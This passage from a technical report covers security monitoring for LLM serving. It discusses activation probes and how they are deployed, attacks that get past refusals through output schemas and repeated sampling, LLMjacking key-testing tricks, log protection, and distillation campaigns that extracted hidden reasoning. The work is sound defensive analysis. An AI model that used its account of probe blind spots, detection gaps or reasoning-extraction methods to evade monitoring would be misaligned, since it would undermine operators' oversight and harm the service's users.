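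Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had used successfully against Beam. Iris cut the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most alarms came before the answer began. For 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack still raised no alarm. The attacker had never faced Iris, so these figures don't measure what someone could achieve by repeatedly attacking the probe.

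In SGLang tests with Beam on four GPUs and up to 64 users at once, the server held back each token until its score was ready. When Iris shared a GPU with the model, 64 users received 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. On its own GPU, Iris reduced output by only 0.6%, but the operator pays for five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. Sharing is therefore better unless delay matters more than cost.

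### Installing a probe in a serving engine

To move from a research notebook to a serving system, a probe needs a way to get activations from a live inference server. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified its own copy of an inference server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that attaches probes from outside through hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model finishes computing.

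The operator writes a short configuration file that names the probe and the layers and tokens it should read. The probe can read the residual stream (the running vector between layers), the output of one component within a layer, or the model's final normalized state. It can either read only the last token of the prompt, which lets it stop a request almost before the reply begins, or read every token of the reply.

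vLLM's shared batches make this difficult. A layer receives one table of vectors with a row for each token, and the arrangement changes from step to step. Suppose that request A has a prompt of six tokens, B has five and C has four:

| Row | Request | Tokens already processed | What the row contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | Fourth token of A's reply |
| 2 | B | 2 | Third token of B's prompt |
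| 3 | B | 2 | Fourth token of B's prompt |
| 4 | B | 2 | Last token of B's prompt |
| 5 | C | 4 | First token of C's reply |

Undercurrent rebuilds this map at every step from the scheduler's records. It finds each row's token position by adding the row's place within its request to the number of tokens already processed, then compares that position with the prompt length. In this example, a probe that reads the last prompt token needs row 4. If the map were off by one row, the server might stop request C because of text generated for request B, so Undercurrent raises an error when it cannot match a row to a request.

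A monitor can also read the wrong vector. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns its latest result and the running total separately to save time. A simple hook would read only the latest result, and the probe would produce plausible but meaningless scores. Undercurrent adds the two, and Khatri confirmed on small test models that the sum matched the vectors from Hugging Face's software to within 0.1%.

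Khatri warns that a probe can become less accurate after an update to the model's weights or the prompt template. The operator's manifest of approved files should therefore pair each probe with the exact model it was tested on, and each release should include a few prompts with known scores.

#### Inline and asynchronous probes

In Undercurrent, an inline probe delays each step by approximately

$$\Delta = \sum_e m_e \,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

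where *m<sub>e</sub>* is the number of vectors that probe *e* reads in the step, *t<sub>c</sub>* is the time to copy one vector and *t<sub>p,e</sub>* is the time to score it. By default, the server waits as long as the probe takes. The operator can set a time limit and choose what happens when it passes. A probe that checks quality might let the reply continue, while a safety probe might end it.

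After five failures in a row, Undercurrent removes the time limit, logs a warning and returns to the default. This seems to be the wrong fallback for a safety probe, because a probe that stops responding could then hold up generation indefinitely. An operator might prefer to stop accepting the affected kind of request until someone repairs the probe.

vLLM weakens inline control in two ways. The engine schedules a whole step before it checks for canceled requests, so at least one more token appears after an alarm. Also, when the server waits up to a time limit for one probe, every request in the batch is delayed, so Khatri recommends asynchronous probes for busy servers.

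An asynchronous probe reads vectors from a queue. Each request has its own queue, which holds 32 vectors by default. When the queue is full, the operator can set Undercurrent to discard the oldest vector, discard the newest or make generation wait.

Khatri tested these rules with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per vector, about twice as long as the model needed for a token. With either discard rule, the reply arrived at normal speed but the probe received only about half of the 1,008 vectors. When generation waited for the probe, the probe received all of them, but the server produced 53% less text per second. A safety team that chooses to discard vectors should record how many each request lost, since a low score means little if the probe missed half the reply.

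#### Measured latency

A small neural probe took about 160 microseconds per vector with GPT-2 on a laptop processor. Eight such probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time per step, which was too little to distinguish from normal variation in speed.

These figures are a poor guide to the delay on a busy commercial server. If a GPU needed 10 milliseconds per step and the probes were no faster, the same eight probes would add 13% to the time per step for one request. With 64 requests in the batch, Khatri's formula gives a delay of 82 milliseconds per step. Iris can follow 64 users with a small loss of speed partly because it runs on a GPU, whereas Undercurrent copies each vector from the GPU to the main processor before scoring it.

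Undercurrent's vLLM support is also experimental. It works with a narrow range of versions, Khatri has validated it only with a single model worker, and it requires the operator to switch off CUDA graphs, a common way to speed up GPUs. It is useful for trials and small services, but the SGLang measurements are the better guide to the overhead in a large service.

### Schemas and decoding settings

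A schema, a logit bias or a high temperature affects the choice of token after the model has computed its activations for the current step. The chosen token then becomes input for the next step, even if the schema allowed no other. A probe that follows the reply can therefore read activations for text that the caller forced the model to write. The Gemini, Anthropic and cyber-misuse studies don't describe any tests of attacks through schemas or decoding settings, so it is only an inference that a probe would recognize such attacks.

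Decoding settings such as temperature do not change the model's activations on the prompt, so a probe that reads them gives a harmful request the same score at any temperature, apart from rounding. If a caller keeps resending a request that the probe recognizes, the probe flags every attempt, including any that the model would have answered. If the probe misses the request, it also misses every repeat and has no new chance to detect the harm until the reply begins. Very high temperatures could make its scores on the reply less reliable, because the text becomes less like the probe's training data.

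Harmful text in a schema is harder to detect. A probe that reads only the prompt would miss it, as the internal-state filter JBShield did in tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues. The Gemini probes would probably miss it too, unless the server adds the schema to the model's input.

A probe on the reply would at least receive the dictated text, but its score depends on what it learned to detect. If it detects harmful subject matter, dictated text should raise the score much as a harmful prompt does. If it detects signs that the model has decided to help, a dictated sentence may contain none, because the model did not decide to write it. The score might then rise only where the schema lets the model choose its own words. The memory in Iris could help detect requests that a caller splits between prompt and schema, since each score can draw on both parts once the dictated text is in the reply.

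Probes have one clear advantage over circuit breakers, which need the model itself to stop. When a probe raises an alarm, the server can end the request, and no output schema can prevent that.

Attackers can evade probes, as they can any classifier. But testing probes on schema attacks would take few resources. Researchers could rerun the published attacks with a probe on every generated token and compare the scores with those for ordinary schemas. The comparison matters because any forced text is unusual for the model, and a probe that reacts to the forcing itself would flag every developer who uses a schema.

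## What should be logged, and what protects the logs?

In 2024 the security company Sysdig documented a kind of theft it named LLMjacking. Intruders stole cloud credentials from a web server running outdated software and used them to look for language models, apparently to sell access while the account's owner paid the bill. Their tools could test keys for ten AI services, including Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from several companies.

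The intruders sent Claude a request on Bedrock with a maximum reply length of −1 tokens, and Bedrock rejected it with a validation error. A key without permission would have produced an "access denied" error, so the intruders learned that the key worked and that the model was available. They also checked whether the account had invocation logging switched on. Neither request produced a model reply for a text filter to check.

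AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, automatically records which identity called which function. Bedrock's invocation log also holds prompts, replies and settings, but the customer has to switch it on.

| Event | What the audit log shows | What the invocation log adds | Does Sysdig's 2024 rule match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a length limit of −1 | Key, network address, client program, model, error message | Nothing needed to detect the test | Yes |
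| Question about invocation logging | Who asked, and when | Nothing | No |
| Successful model call | Key, network address, client program, model | Prompt, reply, settings, token counts, stop reason | No |
| Activation of another model | Who activated which model | Nothing | No |
| Deletion of the invocation-logging settings | Who deleted them, and when | Nothing | No |

Sysdig published its detection rule for Falco, an open-source monitoring tool. The rule raises a warning when an audit record shows a validation error from a call to Bedrock's InvokeModel function. It doesn't check the length limit, so an honest developer's malformed request triggers it too. These false alarms have probably become more common, because newer Claude models reject temperature settings that older programs still send. A rule that also checked the error message could distinguish an impossible length limit from an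 outdated temperature setting.

The rule also misses newer ways of testing a key. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that intruders were using Converse, a second AWS function for model calls, within 30 days of its introduction. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes two scripts that test stolen keys by sending a valid Converse request with a one-word prompt and a limit of four reply tokens. The 2024 rule doesn't match these tests because Converse calls leave no InvokeModel records and a successful test produces no error.

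These tests still leave a pattern in the audit log. The scripts look up which identity a key belongs to, list the available models in several regions and then try some cheap ones. One script also checks whether the account has promotional credits. Each call is ordinary, but a key that has never used Bedrock and makes all these calls within minutes should trigger an alert. A rule that matches the whole sequence would also still work if the scripts changed the test request.

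An investigator can miss evidence even when the audit log is complete. CloudTrail's standard event history covers 90 days and one region at a time, according to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, and CloudTrail classes model calls as read-only. An investigator who searches only the company's usual region, or filters out read-only events, may find nothing. Customers can set up a separate trail that covers more regions and keeps records for longer.

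### Stolen access in 2026

The thefts have grown since then. In July 2024, Sysdig recorded 61,000 Bedrock requests in three hours, or about six per second. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026), by Google's threat intelligence group and its security business Mandiant, describes a case with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 per second. Some victims lost over $100,000 in a day, and some organizations lost as much as $1 million before anyone revoked the access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

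The figures come from incidents that Mandiant investigated, which are probably more serious than average, so they don't show how common such losses are. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports 35,000 attack sessions against the company's honeypots (decoy servers). That number shows strong interest in exposed AI servers but is little help in estimating how many real ones intruders have entered.

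An operator can calculate its own worst case. Sysdig did so for Claude 2, using a quota of 500,000 tokens per minute, an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, the 1,440 minutes in a day and four regions. In dollars per day, the result is

$$500 \times 0.016 \times 1{,}440 \times 4 = 46{,}080$$

Blocking three unused regions would cut this to $11,520. At the $100,000 a day that Mandiant observed, each hour of delay costs about $4,200, so someone who checks the bill once a day will usually notice too late.

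Intruders most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud identity tokens. Some found keys in public code repositories, and one group tricked users into pasting active session tokens into a fake sign-up page. Once inside, intruders searched for more credentials and in some cases exploited flaws in the software that routes requests to models. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a growing division of labor between groups that break in and groups that sell the access.

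The sellers combine stolen keys behind gateways that the report calls "LLM Mixers". According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), one such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single company with almost $1 million in costs. The victim's log for a stolen key would mix requests from many unrelated people, so sudden variety in languages, client programs or settings would be another warning sign.

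Several of Mandiant's victims had never activated a model service before the intruders did, so the report recommends treating any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident. This alert is easy to run because activations are rare and appear in the audit log. The log also records requests for a higher quota, which an intruder may make after reaching the existing limit. The report also recommends spending caps, quotas for each model, and keys that work only for approved models, which limit the damage even when every alert fails.

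One intruder repeatedly created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the calls had cost. A limit on each account would do little to stop this. The operator needs to log which identity created each account, so that it can add up the accounts' use and revoke the credential used to create them.

### Compromised gateways

A gateway is a valuable target because it often holds keys for several model providers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft report from August, describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including the exploitation of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The attackers harvested credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. A month earlier, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reported cryptomining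 through hijacked gateways.

Cryptocurrency mining uses the gateway's processor and needs no model calls, so even a complete log of model calls would not reveal it. To detect it, an operator needs records from the machine itself, such as new processes, long periods of heavy processor use and connections to unfamiliar addresses. An alert when an unexpected process reads the stored provider keys would help detect credential theft.

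Intruders who copy a provider key can call the provider directly. These calls don't pass through the gateway, so its log looks normal, but they still appear on the provider's bill. If the gateway recorded 40 million tokens in a day and the provider charged for 52 million, 12 million tokens are unaccounted for. Retries and time zone differences can cause small gaps, so the operator should first measure the usual gap. Restricting each provider key to the gateway's network address would block many of these direct calls.

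### What one record should contain

A useful log record lets an investigator reconstruct how the server produced a reply and who asked for it. The table compares such a record with the generative AI conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard that gives software records common names so that different tools can read them. These conventions were still in development in late 2025, the date of the version used here, so individual fields may have changed.

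| Field | What to store | OpenTelemetry conventions, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller and key | Account, key identifier (never the key itself), creator of the account | General user fields only |
| Client | Network address, program name and version | General network fields |
| Model | Name requested and exact version that replied | Both |
| Decoding settings | Requested and effective values, including logit bias and seed | Requested values of common settings; no logit bias |
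| Output schema | Hash of the full text | Output type, such as JSON; no hash |
| Template and configuration | Hashes that match the approved manifest | None |
| Token counts | Input and output, including hidden reasoning | Input and output |
| Ending | Stop reason or error code | Both |
| Filters and probes | Score, threshold, monitor version, decision | An optional evaluation event can hold a score |
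| Prompt and reply | A reference to a separate, restricted store | Optional; off by default |

OpenTelemetry covers most of what an engineer needs to investigate slow or failed requests. Its largest gaps concern safety, but an operator can fill them with custom fields. Starting from the standard makes sense because common names let the operator combine records from the gateway, the engine and outside tools.

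The difference between requested and effective settings can decide an investigation. In the earlier two-token example at a temperature of 1, the complying token has a 2.9% chance, and a top-p of 0.95 removes it. Suppose the caller set no top-p and received a harmful reply. A record of the request alone would show an empty field, whatever value the server used. If the effective top-p was 1, the reply may have been an unlucky draw. If it was 0.95, with no schema or logit bias, the model could not have produced this reply from those logits, so the investigator should look for a changed template or a faulty sampler.

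Nobody can recover a schema from its hash, so the operator has to store one full copy of each distinct schema under its hash. Sending the same schema a million times adds only one full copy. The same applies to templates and system prompts.

The server should log each request when it arrives and again when it ends. If a caller disconnects halfway through a streamed reply, they may already have received the harmful part, and a server that logs only completed requests would have no record of it. The server should also log rejected requests, since the −1 test produced only rejections.

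Filter and probe scores can be interpreted only with the monitor's version and threshold. A request that scores 0.6 might be blocked in March but allowed in April, after an update. Without the version, an analyst could mistake the effect of the update for a change in callers' behavior.

### Fourteen threats and their records

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose a much broader set of records. They argue that operators should expect security failures and prepare to investigate them, as companies already do for ordinary computers. They divide threats into 14 categories with 43 routes of attack and suggest what to monitor for each route. The categories follow a technical reference under development in Singapore.

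Several of the suggested signals depend on data that a text log doesn't contain:

| Threat | Suggested signal | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of training data | Repeated requests at a temperature of 0 or with a narrow top-p | Many ordinary programs use a temperature of 0 |
| Extraction of training data | Log probabilities sent to callers without special access | The log has to record whether the server returned them |
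| Overload of the server | A sharp fall in cache hits, for example from 40% to 2% | A customer's new software release can have the same effect |
| Tampering with a running server | Unexpected access to the model's files or memory | The signal comes from the machine, not from the request |
| Tampering with monitoring data | A mismatch between the events sent and the events received | Some events go missing on a busy network |
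| Leaks through logs | A fall in the share of sensitive fields that the software masks | Someone has to label the sensitive fields first |

Because this is a position paper arguing for a monitoring scheme, it reports no measured detection or false alarm rates for its signals. Most of the signals would be weak alone. For example, a temperature of 0 becomes more suspicious when the same caller also sends thousands of nearly identical prompts and requests log probabilities. The paper suggests measuring how similar prompts are by counting the characters that differ between them.

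The proposal's 43 routes do not include a schema that a caller supplies to prevent a refusal, although the researchers recommend checking the structure of data that outside tools return. They also recommend logging much more than most operators could store, including the raw prompt, retrieved documents, the model's internal states and records of graphics memory. An operator with limited resources would do better to start with the request record and the audit log, which cover the thefts that Sysdig and Mandiant documented.

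### Protecting the log

In the first case Sysdig described, the intruders only checked whether invocation logging was on. OAI Reverse Proxy, a program for sharing access to models, rejects AWS keys from accounts that log prompts, so switching on invocation logging may deter some thieves. Later intruders deleted the logging settings. CloudTrail still recorded the deletion and the model calls that followed, but its records of those calls identify only the model, not the prompts or settings used.

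An operator should therefore receive an alert as soon as anyone disables a log. Planned deletions are rare, so the alert would raise few false alarms. AWS also lets an organization set central limits on what its accounts may do, which can stop even an account's own administrators from deleting a log.

Logging can also stop without any such command, for example if a disk fills up or a network rule changes. The operator can catch this by sending a test request every few minutes and raising an alarm if its record does not arrive.

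The gateway and the engine should be able to add records but not read, change or delete them. Investigators need only read access. If the log is kept in a separate cloud account with its own credentials, an intruder who takes over the model servers can't erase existing records.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each record *r<sub>i</sub>* gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

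$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the double bar joins the two pieces of data. If someone alters record 500 of 1,000, the hashes from 500 onwards no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole file could recompute them all, so the server has to send the latest hash to another system at regular intervals. With hourly copies, the intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of records unnoticed. CloudTrail does a version of this with signed summary files that each contain the hash of the one before.

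A hash chain reveals tampering but can't restore the original record. Append-only storage preserves the record by blocking changes and deletions for a fixed period. This creates a privacy problem when customer data is stored there by mistake, because the operator can't easily remove it. Prompt text therefore belongs in a store that allows deletion, and the append-only log should hold only a reference to it.

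Neither method helps if the record was false when it was written. A compromised gateway can log a temperature of 0.7 for a request that used 2, and the chain will preserve the wrong number. The engine should write its own record of the effective settings so the operator can compare it with the gateway's.

Logs can also help intruders. In Mandiant's cases, some intruders searched access logs for credentials to other systems. Software should therefore remove keys, passwords and session tokens before it writes a record, because they can't be deleted from an append-only log later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel service that books a flight correctly while its logging software stores the customer's full card number and security code. An operator can test whether secrets are being removed by sending a fake key through the system and searching the logs for it.

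### Monitoring without prompt text

Most of the thefts described here would be visible without reading any prompts. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* gives an example from a wider cloud intrusion, reconstructed from CloudTrail records. The intruder used eight identities in four accounts over 16 days and at one point made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds, or about 400 per second. Ordinary software can work at that speed, so the rate is suspicious mainly when the identity belongs to a person.

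Request settings can also distinguish callers without revealing what they wrote. One stolen request that Sysdig published had a temperature of 0.94, a top-p of 0.58 and a limit of 2,000 tokens. If a company's own programs always use the same few combinations, an unfamiliar combination suggests a new program or user.

Metadata reveals much less about what someone wanted from the model. Sysdig needed the text saved by invocation logging to tell that about 95% of the stolen prompts involved role-play. An operator can't use token counts and network addresses to distinguish a long story from instructions for a weapon. To detect harmful content, the operator has to analyze the text or the model's activations.

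The server can do that analysis while the text is still in memory. It runs its filters and probes, stores their scores and deletes the prompt and reply. For seed checks, it can verify a random sample immediately and keep only the result. But the operator then can't rescore old conversations with a better filter or find out whether an alarm was justified.

Keeping the text of flagged exchanges for a limited time is a reasonable compromise. At the rates Anthropic measured for its probe and classifier in December 2025, a service with ten million daily requests would store 550,000 exchanges a day if it kept everything the probe flagged, but 5,000 if it kept only the refusals. The operator cannot find what the system missed by reviewing refusals alone, so it also needs to keep a small random sample of the other exchanges, at least from customers who have agreed to it.

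An operator can use hashes to detect that a caller is repeating a prompt, even after deleting the prompt's text. An ordinary hash is a poor choice because anyone who obtains the log can hash likely prompts and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents such guessing by anyone who doesn't have the secret key used to compute it. But both kinds detect only exact repeats, so they would miss most of the variations in a Best-of-N attack.

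Some providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider generally agrees not to store prompts and replies after answering the request. Inline monitors can still work, but later investigations lose their main evidence, and the customer may hold the only copy of the conversation. Both sides should agree in advance on who keeps what, and on whether "zero" includes monitor scores, schemas, uploaded files and exchanges that a filter has flagged. Schemas are easy to forget, but their field names and permitted values can contain confidential information.

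If the operator keeps text, few people should be able to read it. The operator could require investigators to state a reason and get a colleague's approval, end their access after a few days, and keep a separate record of every search. Strict rules can slow investigations, as Anthropic's privacy controls did when it was diagnosing its 2025 faults. Operators can reduce the delay by agreeing on an emergency procedure beforehand and by letting customers submit faulty conversations.

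Metadata needs protection as well. Times, network addresses and token counts can show when a person works, where they are and how often they use a service. Under European data protection law, such records are personal data if they relate to an identifiable person, even if they contain no text from the conversation.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The system's provider and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other European or national law provides otherwise. A company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants probably falls under these rules, though a chatbot isn't high-risk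 merely because it uses a language model.

Under the 2024 text, the duties apply to listed uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. An operator should check the amended Act before relying on the later dates.

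Separate rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most capable models must track, document and report serious incidents. A developer without request logs would have trouble explaining what happened, although the Act sets no six-month minimum for keeping logs for this purpose.

The Act doesn't list the decoding settings or schema hashes that a language-model server should record, so an operator could comply while keeping a log of little use in an investigation. Storage is a weak reason to leave them out. If a metadata record takes 2 kilobytes, ten million requests a day produce 20 gigabytes, or about 3.6 terabytes in six months. Full text at 10,000 tokens per request would take roughly 20 times as much. Default retention settings are more likely to cause a violation, because CloudTrail's standard event history covers only half of the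 required six months.

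## How are requests that look harmless one by one connected?

An attacker can spread an attack over many requests, each of which looks ordinary in its own log record. A stateful monitor keeps running totals across requests, accounts and days, so it can detect patterns that no single record contains.

In the two-token example at a temperature of 1, one attempt has a 2.9% chance of producing a complying opening, and a hundred attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If the operator allows ten attempts per account, the chance falls to

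$$1 - (1 - 0.0293)^{10} \approx 26\%$$

But ten accounts with ten attempts each have a hundred attempts in total, which brings the chance back to 95%. A cap therefore has to apply to the combined attempts of linked accounts. It also has to count attempts over a long period, because a daily cap of ten still allows a single account a hundred attempts in ten days.

Real attackers can have far more than ten accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proxy service that resold access to models and ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With ten attempts on each account, even a request that succeeds on average once in 100,000 tries would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

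### What to count

Exact matching misses reworded prompts, and counting every request would block honest programs that send thousands a day. A monitor can instead group prompts that are nearly the same. One common measure, the Jaccard similarity, splits each prompt into overlapping pieces and divides the number of pieces that both prompts contain by the number that either contains:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

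A monitor can measure the similarity of two prompts by dividing the number of neighboring word pairs they share by the number of distinct pairs in both prompts combined. "Write a short poem about winter rain" has six such pairs, and four stay the same if "summer" replaces "winter". The two prompts have eight distinct pairs between them, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. Best-of-N attacks scramble letters and capitals, so to catch them the monitor should convert the text to lower case and compare short runs of characters instead of words.

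Within each group, refusals are probably more useful to count than attempts. In the two-token example, every failed attempt is a refusal, so stopping a caller after ten refusals leaves the same 26% chance of success as a cap of ten attempts. A developer who sends one harmless prompt a thousand times gets few refusals and rarely reaches the limit.

Refusals can also give early warning. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), one AI lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. A monitor that counted the failures could have raised an alarm before that attack began.

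| Signal | What it may reveal | Honest callers who look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate prompts | Repeated sampling, or one template applied to many tasks | Programs with a fixed prompt |
| Many refusals of similar prompts | A search for wording that works | Safety evaluators |
| Many decoding settings for one prompt | A search for settings that weaken refusals | Developers tuning a program |
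| Log probabilities requested with many different biases | Extraction of model details | Researchers |
| Shared payment details | One buyer behind several accounts | Departments of one company |
| Shared network address | One machine or proxy | Offices, universities, mobile networks |
| Same client software and timing | One script running several accounts | Users of a popular coding tool |

A sweep over temperatures appears as a series of rejected requests on models that accept only the default temperature, so the monitor has to count rejected requests too.

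### How strongly a shared detail links two accounts

A matching detail is stronger evidence that two accounts belong to the same operator when few accounts share it. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and the odds that two random accounts belong to the same operator are 1 to 1,000,000. If 20% of accounts use the same client program, a match on it multiplies the odds by at most 5. A match on an office address that one account in a thousand uses multiplies them by at most 1,000. Together these raise the odds to at most 1 to 200, so the accounts are probably unrelated. If the two accounts also share a payment card that no other account uses, the odds rise by a factor of up to 500,000, to at most about 2,500 to 1.

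This multiplication assumes that the matches are independent, but they often aren't, since colleagues in one office tend to use the same software. Linking accounts on any single match would be worse, because one busy address could put thousands of strangers under a shared cap.

Attackers also try to remove the matches that link their requests. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress in a February 2026 memo that employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had reached OpenAI's models through disguised third-party routers. A monitor that relied only on network addresses would record the routers' addresses, not DeepSeek's.

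### Campaigns to copy models

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described campaigns to copy their models by distillation. Most of the prompts are for ordinary tasks, such as coding or data analysis, so a text filter is unlikely to flag them. The companies treat copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards.

The table gives figures for several campaigns. The averages assume that each campaign spread its traffic evenly over its accounts.

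| Campaign, as the target company describes it | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax against Claude, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba against Claude, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 a day |
| Moonshot against Claude, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |
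| Xiaomi against Claude, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in total |
| Campaign against Gemini, reported in February | Over 100,000 | Not published | – |

A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have stopped the average account in any campaign with published account numbers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, but even on the busiest day, the average account sent about as many requests as one active developer's program might.

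#### What exposed them

In the February cases, DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation, but the metadata matched public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ordinary customers also try new models, but hundreds of accounts that switch together and keep sending the same kind of task are much easier to link.

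The later campaigns differed in how easy they were to detect from their prompts. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning. Near-duplicate counting should work well against this repetition. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, so those prompts had the natural variety of real use.

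Both companies then saved the encrypted reasoning that came with Claude's replies and had Claude convert it back to text in a new session. A monitor can detect an encrypted block reappearing in an unrelated session without relying on the wording of any prompt. On its newest models, Anthropic now restricts each block to the account that created it and accounts linked to that one. It automatically links accounts within the same organization, which also keeps the restriction from interrupting honest customers.

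OpenAI's July case involved a similar method. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports low-level activity from July 1, a surge on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. The surge involved only four prompts per user, so the pattern was visible mainly across accounts.

In one attack in the campaign against Gemini, the attackers told the model to write its reasoning in the language of the user's message. Google says its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

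#### What the companies did

All three companies blocked accounts. OpenAI also tightened its sign-up controls, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users decrypt reasoning from another conversation. By November it was banning thousands of accounts, and tens of thousands in some weeks, often a whole network at once, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report.

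Anthropic tries to attribute accounts to an organization before acting, so that it can remove them together. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An operator can therefore trace shared infrastructure to a reseller without learning which customer sent a given request.

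In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. Anthropic also set stricter usage limits for accounts that kept trying, and on September 24 it resumed charging for requests that its more accurate safeguards block. It gave up meaningful revenue by refusing paying distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens.

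The reduction came from classifiers, bans and restrictions on reasoning together, so it doesn't show how much account linking contributed. Anthropic also can't count data that left undetected. Even when the full reasoning is protected, other models can still learn a lot from summaries of it. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

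#### Outside assessments

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that were attacked. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking a core group of the July accounts to Moonshot, and OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was related. Counts can also change. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The September figure was more than five times as large, perhaps because the campaign grew, Anthropic linked more accounts to it, or both.

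In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the general accusation in a joint advisory (2026), which names six companies and says they extracted billions of tokens from American models. The Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry. The value of the copied data is therefore still in dispute, but the evidence that large groups of accounts acted together is stronger, because three companies separately reported similar patterns.

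The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, since a campaign that uses several services may look small on each.

Attackers switch between services. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards made the attack less effective, and moved to an older Claude model and another company's leading model. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) cited a report in The Information that Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The timing would fit attackers moving to Google from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had recently tightened their defenses, but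 it doesn't prove that they did.

### What decoy servers recorded

When a server has no login, its operator has less information for linking requests, because callers have no accounts or payment details. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. Over four weeks from late October 2026, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 network addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything.

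| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Listing models, checking versions and server health | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looking for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on other software | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Unauthorized use of a model | 5.8% | 630 |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract prompts | 1.8% | 32 |
| Tampering with models or administrative routes | 0.7% | 342 |

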